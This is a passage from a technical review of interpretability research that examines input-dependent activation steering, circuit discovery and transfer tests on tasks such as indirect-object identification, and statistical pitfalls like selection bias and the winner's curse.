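Several methods therefore set the strength separately for each input. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes two of them. One trains a second network to choose the strength, and the other, MERA, pushes an activation harder the further it lies from the boundary between the two classes. A third method, AlphaSteer, learns a full transformation of the activations. Its number of parameters grows with the square of the activations' dimension, to about 17 million for 4,096 dimensions,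 so it can easily overfit when data are scarce. Flexible models of drug effects have the same weakness, and reviewers of clinical trials found most claims based on them not credible.

The direction may also need to change from input to input. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that each input has its own axis in activation space and that steering needs one component along this axis and another at right angles to it. In the simplest version of its formula, the effect is proportional to cos θ × sin θ, where θ is the angle between the vector and the axis. The effect is greatest at 45 degrees and only about a third as large at 10 or 80 degrees. A fixed vector forms different angles with different inputs' axes, so its effect would vary even if every input needed the same kind of change. Multiplying the two components is an assumption, though,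 and other formulas would also give uneven effects.

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses a steering direction for each input. For each attention head it steers, the method sorts the training activations that show the concept into two to six clusters, does the same for those that don't, and pairs the clusters so that the resulting directions are as similar as possible. On a new input, it uses either the nearest cluster's direction or the one that best aligns with the input's activation. The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so that a model couldn't do well by always replying "I don't know". On questions not used for fitting, IDEEA beat the best fixed-direction method by 9.9% on average.

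A statistician would want the method compared with the best single treatment, and the gain over it suggests that no single direction is best for every input. But IDEEA, unlike a treatment rule, assigns directions by similarity and never estimates which direction has the largest effect on which inputs. This is like prescribing a drug because a patient resembles a certain group, without having compared the drugs within that group. The gain could also come from better directions instead of better matching. To separate the two, researchers can give each input a random direction from the same set. Unlike in a clinical trial, they can also run every direction on the same input and calculate how much of the best possible gain IDEEA achieves.

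### Which views the evidence supports

Proponents of the first view can't dismiss all of this variation as noise. On multiple-choice questions, the effects are measured exactly and the vectors are stable, yet steering still has the opposite of the intended effect on a third of the inputs. The average effect is a fair summary of a dataset in which 3% of inputs are anti-steerable, but a poor one when half are.

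The fourth view, that uneven results often come from the intervention, has the most support. The best predictors of success are properties of the intervention: how well the vector matches the training differences, whether it also promotes a letter, and how strong it is. So a researcher who finds that an honesty vector works on 60% of inputs has learned more about the vector than about how the model represents honesty.

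The second view has weaker support. In some of Tan and colleagues' datasets, much of the variation came from the answer format, so explaining it doesn't require separate mechanisms. IDEEA's clusters are consistent with a concept occupying several regions of activation space, but a network could process all of those regions in the same way. Proponents of the third view can reasonably cite anti-steerable inputs as evidence against the claim that a vector is the model's direction for a behaviour, but those inputs don't rule out the weaker claim that adding the vector promotes the behaviour on average.

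Apart from the split by answer letter, none of these studies predicts from the unsteered run alone which inputs within one behaviour will respond to steering. Researchers could attempt this with data they already collect by measuring the effect on each input, subtracting the part due to the letter, fitting the remainder to properties of the unsteered run on half of the inputs, and testing the fit on the other half. It would also help to know whether the same inputs are anti-steerable in different models. Steerability by dataset had a rank correlation of 0.77 between Llama and Qwen, but that doesn't show whether steering fails on the same questions in both. If it does, the cause probably lies in the questions; otherwise, researchers would have to look for it inside each model.

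## Does a different circuit mean a different mechanism?

The second view implies that a network uses different components for different groups of inputs. Researchers can check this by searching for a circuit in each group and comparing the circuits. These nearly always differ, but researchers disagree about why. The network may compute the answer differently in each group, the search may be noisy, or several subsets of the network may each be enough for the same computation.

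### A circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, argue that the differences can be real. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit for a single prompt from one ordinary run, without a corrupted prompt. It works backwards from the answer, looking for what made each attention head attend to one token instead of another. That depends on a score:

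score = vector of the attending token × the head's weight matrix × vector of the attended token

1. Start with the heads that directly raise the logit of the right answer, and note which tokens they attend to.
2. Split each token's vector into the outputs of earlier components, which add up in the residual stream. Split the head's matrix into channels, each sensitive to one direction in those vectors.
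3. Treat every combination of an earlier component and a channel as a candidate signal, and estimate how much each one adds to the head's attention.
4. Remove candidates, starting with the largest, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
5. Do the same for the heads that sent those signals, and continue until there are none left to trace.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits average 154 edges, compared with 639 for the earlier version of the method.

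Franco and colleagues traced circuits on IOI prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders, then grouped the circuits by overlap. In an ABBA prompt the correct name comes first ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave"), and in a BABA prompt it comes second ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave"). GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order, with no visible effect of wording. The circuits of Pythia-160M, an open research model, formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording.

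In GPT-2 small, both clusters include the name mover L9H9, but it receives very different signals in each. One BABA prompt reads "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and L8H6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", so L9H9 attends to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt, the second item is the wrong name, and L9H9 instead receives more general cues about parallel structure. Franco and colleagues similarly found that a multilingual model's circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts shared many components but often used language-specific signals.

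The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the clusters. A language model wrote each description after reading passages in which that signal was strong. For 63% of GPT-2 small's signals, the description fitted such passages significantly better than random ones. Franco and colleagues call these interpretations suggestive but not conclusive.

### Testing one group's circuit on another

A transfer test takes a circuit found on one group of prompts and measures its faithfulness on another. Rai and colleagues ran such tests on 32 variants of four tasks, including the two name orders. The results below are for GPT-2 small, with edges scored in two ways. Every circuit has 5% of the network's edges, so none has an advantage in size.

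| Scoring method | Circuit found on | Faithfulness on ABBA | Faithfulness on BABA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate | ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Gradient estimate | BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Direct patching | ABBA | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Direct patching | BABA | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The BABA circuit does about as well on ABBA prompts as the ABBA circuit does, but the ABBA circuit does much worse on BABA prompts. BABA prompts seem to need something extra, which fits the idea of a special signal for the second name. But the test can't show whether the signals differ on ABBA prompts, because an edge in these circuits carries everything that one component sends to another.

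Most comparisons gave a similarly mixed result. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than resampling the test prompts would explain. They treat the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their best evidence of different mechanisms. Circuits in those pairs overlapped by 0.30 to 0.48, while circuits from two halves of one dataset overlapped by 0.58.

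Three of the seven come from replacing names with labels such as "Person X" in IOI, which caused failures in all three models. This change may well require a different method, because the prompt now ends in "to Person" and the network can look up which letters followed "Person" earlier, which it can't do with ordinary names. Three more involve entity binding, where the question is about the last of eight items in one variant and an earlier item in the other. Neither arithmetic nor sequence completion produced a two-way failure, so changing the surface form doesn't always matter.

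### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues also show that one circuit can combine two mechanisms and still score well. They used arithmetic prompts, entity-binding prompts, or an equal mixture of the two to search for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
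| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges (98%) also appear in at least one single-task circuit. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores would have no reason to suspect that it covers two unrelated tasks. But this doesn't happen in every mixture. With a cruder scoring method, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding.

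Their remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the prompts before searching for circuits. It scores every edge for each prompt, keeps the edges that make up 99% of that prompt's total score, and compresses the result to 20 numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then groups similar prompts, and the usual search finds a circuit for each group. On mixtures of tasks, the method produced seven groups each for GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 11 for Llama. Every group contained prompts from a single task.

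The method did less well within a task than across different tasks, which are an easy test. The automatic rule for choosing the number of groups produced too many, so Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of variants. In the seven pairs with two-way failures, 87% to 100% of prompts fell into a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But the groups' circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of the seven pairs, and circuits from random groups showed a boundary in two. In the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

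It is also unclear how much grouping improves faithfulness. In the table above, one circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Rai and colleagues also scored each held-out prompt with whichever group's circuit suited it best, but choosing among several circuits can raise the score even if the groups are random, so they use this comparison only to check that the circuits together cover the data. The main benefit of grouping is that each circuit should be easier to interpret if the groups are right.

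### Circuits that differ but do the same work

Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt listed five words, then a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the network had to produce the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, or from a control set that mixed the bands in natural proportions. The team ran three searches for each of the five conditions, with fresh words each time, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

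The structure of the circuits alone might suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger. The share of edges that appeared in all five conditions fell from 65.5% in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest. Circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlaps were 0.385 and 0.366, so two searches on the same band disagreed almost as much as searches on different bands.

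To find out whether the differences matter, Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one, and measured how much accuracy rose in each:

transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the edges' own condition

In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points in the "specific" edges' own condition and 73.3 in the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model. Edges that helped only with rare words would have an efficiency close to zero. Around 90% of the "specific" edges were found by only one of the three searches, so the search seems to select somewhat arbitrarily among edges that are useful for every band.

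The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. The edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Unlike in the first task, circuits for rare words were not consistently bigger.

Researchers can see these differences only if they test exact edges. If a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B but not the one from A to C, edge-level evaluation keeps only the first connection, while source-level evaluation keeps every connection out of A. Source-level evaluation can't distinguish two circuits that use different connections from the same heads. It also makes incomplete circuits look better. In the largest model, it raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions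 by 85 percentage points.

### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

A negative result means little if the tests couldn't have given a positive one, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the network had to either copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads from the upper three layers impaired copying but not recall from the table, and removing the multilayer perceptrons did the reverse.

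The full procedure detected the difference in all six networks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21. Each circuit was right only 58% of the time on the other rule when the choice was between the two rules' answers, and transfer efficiency was about −6%. The word-frequency study is therefore unlikely to have missed two largely separate mechanisms, but the control doesn't show whether the tests would detect mechanisms that share most of their components.

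The study could also have missed small differences. An advantage for the circuit's own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study did find that edges helped their own condition by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others, a significant difference in every model. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the resample ablation, because it vanished under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation.

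That explanation is weak for the three largest models. Zero ablation reduced all the gains in these models to less than half a percentage point, which left almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, but too uncertain to be significant. A small amount of real specialisation therefore remains possible.

The circuits are also coarse. The search either keeps an edge at every position in the text or removes it everywhere, so transfer could succeed even if rare and common words used the same edge at different positions. The study also didn't look at separate features within a component. Makou and colleagues did find one difference that they can't explain. In the full models, answers settled later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61% to 72%).

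### Almost separate circuits for one task

Circuits can differ even when the inputs are the same. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for sets of edges that could do a task when every other edge was set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the other name on every prompt, though they shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Twenty such circuits had only 11 edges common to all of them.

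Chen and colleagues also prove that such alternatives exist under mild assumptions. The number of possible subsets grows so quickly with the size of the network that some very different subsets must have almost the same total effect on the output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference doesn't change the network's answer.

They conclude that several mechanisms for one task are active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which respond to an ablation. Their results don't fully support this. Removing the first circuit from the network left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place but cut accuracy to 46%, so the second circuit doesn't work independently of the first. The few shared edges may be essential, or the rest of the network may interfere.

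Their smallest circuit shows that a set of edges can do a task in a way that the full network doesn't. Its three edges run from the input through the first multilayer perceptron to head L10H7 and then to the output, and it gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. In the intact network, L10H7 favours the wrong name. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends to all tokens equally and suppresses each name in proportion to how often it occurs. It then suppresses the repeated name more, which leaves the right one ahead.

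A stricter criterion leaves fewer alternative circuits. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two IOI circuits was 0.06 when they only had to solve the task, but 0.34 when they had to match the network's probabilities for every token. So part of the variety comes from requiring circuits to reproduce so little of the network's behaviour.

One result from Chen and colleagues supports treating the two name orders separately. When they excluded the three edges, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole, but it still found good circuits for ABBA prompts and for BABA prompts.

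### Comparing the tests

Structural overlap is the weakest of the tests. Low overlap can come from a noisy search or from interchangeable edges, so researchers need repeated searches on the same kind of input as a baseline. High overlap doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same, because the same head can receive different signals, as L9H9 does.

Transfer is better evidence because it tests what the circuits do, but a failure in one direction is hard to interpret. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits for the two more common bands were 71.7% accurate on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. Size can't explain the one-way failures that Rai and colleagues found, because their circuits all had the same share of edges. The 5% limit on edges may still exclude some that matter more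 for one group than for the other.

Swapping internal states avoids the problem of choosing edges. Makou and colleagues copied the last token's state from a prompt in one frequency band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did no better. But these figures come from the layer where swaps worked best, which was always late in the network. By then the state may already contain the answer, so the result shows that the network stores answers in the same form for rare and common words, but it is little evidence of how the network found them.

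Both sides can be right because they changed different things about the inputs. Copying a sequence takes the same steps whether its words are rare or common, so there was little reason to expect a second mechanism. Changing the order of the names changes which cues identify the right one. "Choose the second name" works for every BABA prompt but no ABBA prompt. Makou and colleagues claim that structure alone can't establish a different mechanism, not that all differences between circuits are illusory. The case that name order changes the mechanism also rests on the signals and on the failed transfer from ABBA to BABA.

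An experiment on those signals could settle the question for name order. Researchers could remove the "second item" signal to L9H9 from BABA prompts and the more general cues from ABBA prompts, then remove each from the other kind of prompt wherever it occurs. If there are two mechanisms, each removal should do much more damage to its own kind of prompt, as in the small networks with two rules. If both removals damage both kinds about equally, the circuits probably describe one mechanism. The changes would need to be the same size, and removing random signals of that size would provide a baseline.

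Researchers could also copy a signal from a BABA prompt into an ABBA prompt, such as "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". Suppose they copy the signal that L8H6 writes at "to". If this signal makes L9H9 attend to the second item, L9H9 should shift its attention from "Justin" to "Daniel" and favour the wrong name. The test works only if the network also marks "Daniel" as the second item, so they would have to check that first.

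## How the choice of inputs and settings inflates success

Makou and colleagues swapped internal states between prompts with rare and common words, and reported success rates from the layer where the swaps worked best. Researchers make many choices like this, which affect scores in different ways. If they leave out inputs that the unmodified network gets wrong, they change what the score measures, but it can still be accurate for the remaining inputs. If they leave out inputs on which the intervention failed, they guarantee a good score. And if they try many layers, strengths or components and report the best one's result on the inputs they used to choose it, they overstate its effect.

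### Leaving out the network's mistakes

Many studies test an explanation only on inputs that the network answers correctly. Let p be the share of such inputs. The success rate over all inputs is then

F(all) = p × F(right) + (1 − p) × F(wrong)

and leaving out the mistakes raises it by

F(right) − F(all) = (1 − p) × (F(right) − F(wrong))

Leaving out inputs that the model gets wrong doesn't change the score if the intervention works equally well on those inputs and the rest, and it can never change the score by more than the share of inputs left out. Li and colleagues left out the mistakes of a logic network that got 99.7% of answers right, so this could change a success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, or about 0.6 for swaps, which involve two inputs.

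The gap can be much larger when errors are common. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, prove an equivalent formula and measure the gap in four language models. They gave the models multi-step arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value in each, and checked whether the new answer was right. The formula is the same even though they changed the problem and not the network's activations. GLM-5.3 got 51.5% of 1,000 original problems right. It adapted correctly to the change in 50.7% of all problems, but in 58.1% of those it had originally got right, a gap of 7.4 points. Its rate on the problems it had originally got wrong must therefore have been about 43%. The other three models had gaps of 1.6 to 6.0 points, two of which could be due to chance.

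Difficulty explains part of the gap. Problems with more operations led to more errors and fewer correct adaptations, and differences in the number of operations account for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap. Pan and Pan also counted missing answers as failures. Excluding these answers made all four gaps smaller, but they remained positive.

*Interpretability at Scale* includes the same comparison for swaps of internal states. The language model Alpaca had to say whether a price lay between two bounds, and the proposed explanation was that it checks each bound separately. The best IIA was 0.86 on ordinary inputs, 0.88 on inputs Alpaca got right and 0.71 on 1,000 inputs it got wrong. The researchers thought that Alpaca probably uses the same mechanism whether its answer is right or wrong, partly because 0.71 is far above its accuracy of zero on the inputs it got wrong.

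With yes/no answers, though, a swap that did nothing would count as a success whenever the right answer should change, because the network's wrong answer to the original problem is the right answer to the altered one. On this task, that is probably about half the time, so zero is the wrong baseline. Better evidence for a shared mechanism is that swaps tended to work at the same layers and positions for right and wrong answers. Across locations, IIA on the wrong answers and IIA on ordinary inputs had a correlation of 0.84.

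### Circuits that lose the network's errors

A circuit can reproduce nearly all of a network's right answers without explaining its wrong ones. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts, and it got 884 of them wrong. They then checked how often the circuit published by Wang and colleagues, and three others found by automatic search methods, chose the same name as the network. The table gives the results under mean ablation as percentages. Its last two columns cover only prompts with similar margins, as explained below.

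| Circuit | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when it is wrong | Right, similar margins | Wrong, similar margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 99.5 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 14.8 |
| ACDC | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.1 | 11.3 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1 | 41.7 | 81.9 | 42.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.0 | 11.1 |

An overall score would hide this failure. The network errs on less than 1% of the prompts, so the published circuit agrees with it on about 98.8% of them. A circuit that always gave the right name would score slightly higher, at 99.1%, though it would reproduce none of the network's errors.

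One possible explanation is that the network's errors tend to be close calls, where a small difference between circuit and network can change the answer. To control for this, Zhang, Geng and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the network had chosen by a margin within 0.1 logits of the error's margin. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. Every IOI circuit still had a gap under every ablation method, though some gaps became much smaller. For the EAP-IG circuit under resample ablation, the gap fell from 46 points to 22.

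On other tasks, narrow margins explain more of the gap between right and wrong answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the model's edges reproduced 80.0% of its right answers and 54.9% of its wrong ones. The circuit reproduced only 46.7% of the right answers whose margins were similar to those of the wrong answers, so the advantage for right answers disappeared. For Gemma-2-2B on an easier set of questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained in circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges. In the docstring task, one circuit reproduced wrong answers slightly more often than right ones.

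Even after matching margins, the gap could come from random variation outside the circuit. Suppose the network's margin on each prompt is the circuit's margin plus a remainder from everything outside the circuit. The circuit's margins are normally distributed with a mean of 3.5 logits and a standard deviation of 1.2, and the remainders are random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.9. The network then gets about 1% of prompts wrong, mostly those with a strongly negative remainder. On most of these prompts, the circuit alone would give the right name. The circuit agrees with the network only about 7% of the time when the network's margin is −0.3, but about 98% of the time when it is +0.3. A gap as large as the published circuit's could therefore arise even if the errors had no common cause.

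Zhang, Geng and colleagues ran a better test, checking whether adding a limited set of missing components to the published circuit could bring the errors back on new prompts. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position in the text, and selected 63 by rewarding those that reproduced errors and penalising those that lost too many right answers. On 26,000 prompts not used in the search, these additions raised agreement on the 225 errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Adding a constant push towards the wrong name, with the same loss of right answers, reproduced only 20%.

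Random variation alone can't easily explain this improvement, but it involved a tradeoff. The larger circuit gained 137 errors and lost 106 right answers. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5-point drop the team had allowed when choosing the additions.

The team also traced how the 137 recovered errors arise. In one test, they replaced the information that the added heads took from the object in the sentence, such as "bone", with information from a prompt about a snack. This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they repeated the test with the outputs of the S-inhibition heads held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects how these heads steer the name movers, although the published explanation gives it no role. The clusters of failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found around necklaces and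 basketballs therefore seem less likely to be a coincidence. But the test covered only errors that the additions had already recovered, so the proportion corrected doesn't apply to all of the network's errors.

Including more errors in the data used to find a circuit helps only partly. When errors made up half of the total weight in an ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

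### Is it reasonable to test only right answers?

Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that it separates failures of the explanation from failures of the network. Similarly, the Alpaca researchers limited prices to a range that Alpaca handled well because "we need behavior to explain". This is a good argument when the high-level model always gives the right answer. Such a model can't match a network's mistakes, so when a swap fails on an input that the network got wrong, researchers can't tell whether the explanation is at fault.

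The argument supports a claim about how the network gets right answers, but not about how it does the task in general. In the IOI errors that Zhang, Geng and colleagues traced, many of the same heads that normally find the right name produced the wrong one because they received different signals. Dropping those errors therefore removes some of the most informative tests of the mechanism.

Researchers don't need to limit tests of a circuit to inputs the network gets right, because they can compare the circuit's answer with the network's even when the network is wrong. High-level models could also be tested on all inputs if they predicted the network's mistakes. *Interpretability at Scale* notes that such a model could reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% even for a network that often gets the task wrong. Until researchers have such a model, they can test the one they have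 on inputs the network gets right and report the result for errors separately.

### Keeping the inputs on which an intervention worked

Selecting inputs by the result of the intervention inflates its average effect. Suppose an intervention's effects on individual inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 logit. If a researcher keeps only the inputs with positive effects, the average rises to 0.80 logits. That average is correct for those inputs, but almost any intervention would have a positive average if its inputs were selected this way.

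Selection can also be circular when it uses only measurements from before the intervention. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons whose average firing rate doesn't change after a manipulation. Researchers split the neurons by their initial activity and find that the quiet ones became more active. But a neuron that happened to be quiet at the first measurement will tend to be more active at the second even if the manipulation did nothing. The same could happen with steering if researchers generated one unsteered answer per prompt, picked the prompts where that answer scored badly, and compared those same scores with the scores of the steered answers. Generating new unsteered answers for the comparison would remove the problem.

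Medical researchers face a related problem when a treatment affects who is included in the comparison. *Interpretations of Studies on SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Post-acute COVID-19 Sequelae* discusses whether vaccination reduces lasting symptoms among people who catch Covid-19. If the vaccine prevents some infections, the vaccinated people who become infected may differ from the unvaccinated people who do. Those differences could explain a difference in symptoms even if the vaccine had no effect on the illness itself.

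In steering experiments, the same bias can arise when researchers discard incoherent answers. In an invented example with 100 prompts, a judge scores each coherent answer for truthfulness from 0 to 10.

| Prompts | Number | Score without steering | Score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer coherent either way | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer coherent only without steering | 40 | 3 | none |
| Average over coherent answers | | 4.8 | 6.0 |

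Steering made the answers to the harder prompts incoherent, which removed them from the average. This raised the average truthfulness score by 1.2 points without improving any answer.

The statistical remedy is to group people by what would happen to them under each treatment, like the four types of patient in the antidepressant trial. These groups are called principal strata. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* uses them to study telecare, grouping older people by whether they would survive with it and whether they would survive without it. Comparing well-being with and without telecare makes sense only for those who would survive either way. The comparison is fair because the treatment a person receives doesn't change which group they belong to, as *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability* (2026) explains.

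But researchers can't tell from a trial who belongs to which group. Even if telecare never shortens anyone's life, a survivor who received it might have died without it or might have survived anyway. Researchers need assumptions to tell these cases apart, and *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that no real experiment could disprove some of these assumptions. At a University of Pennsylvania conference on clinical trials, the statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen said of one such group in HIV vaccine research, "You have no idea who those individuals are." Devan Mehrotra defended the approach, which his team had chosen in advance for the main analysis of a major trial.

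Researchers can observe a network's output both with and without steering, so they can identify the 60 prompts in the table as a group, on which the effect of steering is exactly zero. If the answers are random samples, they need several per prompt to estimate how often each condition gives a coherent one. They can group prompts this way as long as the outcome they then measure isn't the one that defines the group. For example, they could ask whether a name mover's attention shifts more on prompts where a patch changes the answer. But it would be circular to conclude that the patch works on those prompts, because they were selected for their changed answers.

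### Reporting the best of many settings

A researcher who tries many settings and reports the best one tends to pick one that was both good and lucky. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that this overestimate grows with noise and stricter selection, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger.

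Suppose a steering vector has the same true average effect, 0.30 logits, at each of 20 layers. Effects on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 1, so an average over 25 prompts has a standard error of 0.20. The highest of 20 such averages will typically be about 1.87 standard errors too high:

0.30 + 1.87 × 0.20 = 0.67

The researcher would report more than twice the true effect. If they then test the chosen layer on 25 new prompts, the expected result is 0.30, because the luck that ranked this layer first doesn't carry over to them. The table shows how the exaggeration depends on the number of settings and prompts.

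| Settings tried | Prompts for each | Expected score of the best, same prompts | Expected score on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 144 | 25 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

These figures assume that the errors at different settings are independent. But researchers usually test every layer on the same prompts, so a set of easy prompts raises all the scores. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess for 20 layers falls from 0.37 to 0.26.

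When researchers choose a setting separately for each prompt, lucky results can inflate the measured success rate, and adding more prompts doesn't fix this. Suppose two steering strengths each produce a refusal half the time. For each prompt, a researcher generates four answers at each strength and keeps the strength with more refusals. The average refusal rate measured at the chosen strengths will be about 64% instead of 50%. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026), a study of language models that fill in masked words, describes this problem and solves it by choosing settings with half of the generated answers and scoring them with the other half. This corrects the score, but the chosen setting may still not be the best one.

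Gains measured on the examples used to choose a prompt can vanish on new examples. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts for two language-model checkers and kept versions that did better on 20 consultations. Selection on such a small set could produce gains of 5 to 7 percentage points. On 47 other consultations, the final changes were −2.3 and +0.4 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

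Steering gains can persist under the same test. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) chose layers and strengths on one set of questions and measured success on another, across five random splits. Vectors from the last token of the prompt still scored higher on success than vectors from the average activation over the answer, by 0.20 in a Llama model and 0.29 in a Qwen model.

A comparison can be unfair even on fresh inputs. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used one kind of vector to find the five neighbouring layers where it had the largest effect, then compared several kinds of vector at those layers. They acknowledge that this mildly favours the kind used in the search, since the others might work better at other layers.

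A search can also find structure that isn't there. When the Alpaca researchers ran their search on an untrained network, it found states with an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. The IIA of these states fell to 0% on altered prompts. In the trained Alpaca, the states they found worked just as well on a price range not used in the search (95%, compared with 94% on the original range). Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, even though the team reported the best of three runs and the best location in the network.

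### Choosing features by their activity

Researchers can avoid the winner's curse by choosing components without looking at the effect of intervening on them, but they may then choose components with little effect. This often happens with the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a network's activations. Researchers commonly pick the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour across ordinary prompts, then ablate them or steer with them.

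Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that feature activity on ordinary prompts generally can't determine what an intervention will do. For example, two features that always rise and fall together are equally correlated with a behaviour, even if steering with one changes the output and steering with the other does nothing.

They compared two ways of predicting the effect of steering in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. One used a probe, a linear formula fitted to the relation between a feature's activity and the output. The other used the output's sensitivity to small changes in the activations, as edge attribution patching does. For features chosen by an activity-based method, the sensitivity estimate was typically only 3% to 5% as large as the probe's, and small steering experiments closely matched the sensitivity estimates.

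When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, the sensitivity estimates predicted the direction of the effect correctly 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. This comparison makes the probe look somewhat worse than it is, because the probe reads only the last token. It therefore predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the text, and they counted each such prediction as wrong. When they steered at five times a feature's highest observed activity, most of the sensitivity estimates were off by more than half.

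The method used to choose features also affected results on new prompts. Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features per task on one set of prompts and ablated them on another. The sets chosen by sensitivity had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation or by the probe, for every model and task. They also did better than sets chosen by a more elaborate activity-based method in three of the four models. A weak result from steering with a feature may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong feature.

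In their opening example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that the activity-based method ranked first barely changes this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. They disclose that they chose this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required a contrast between the methods. How often such contrasts occur has to be judged from the tests on new prompts.

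## How many comparisons produce false subgroups and false components

Suppose a researcher ablates each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on eight kinds of prompt and tests whether each average effect differs from zero, for a total of 1,152 tests. At the usual 5% level, about 58 of them would be statistically significant even if no head had any effect. These false positives are a separate problem from the winner's curse, which exaggerates real effects.

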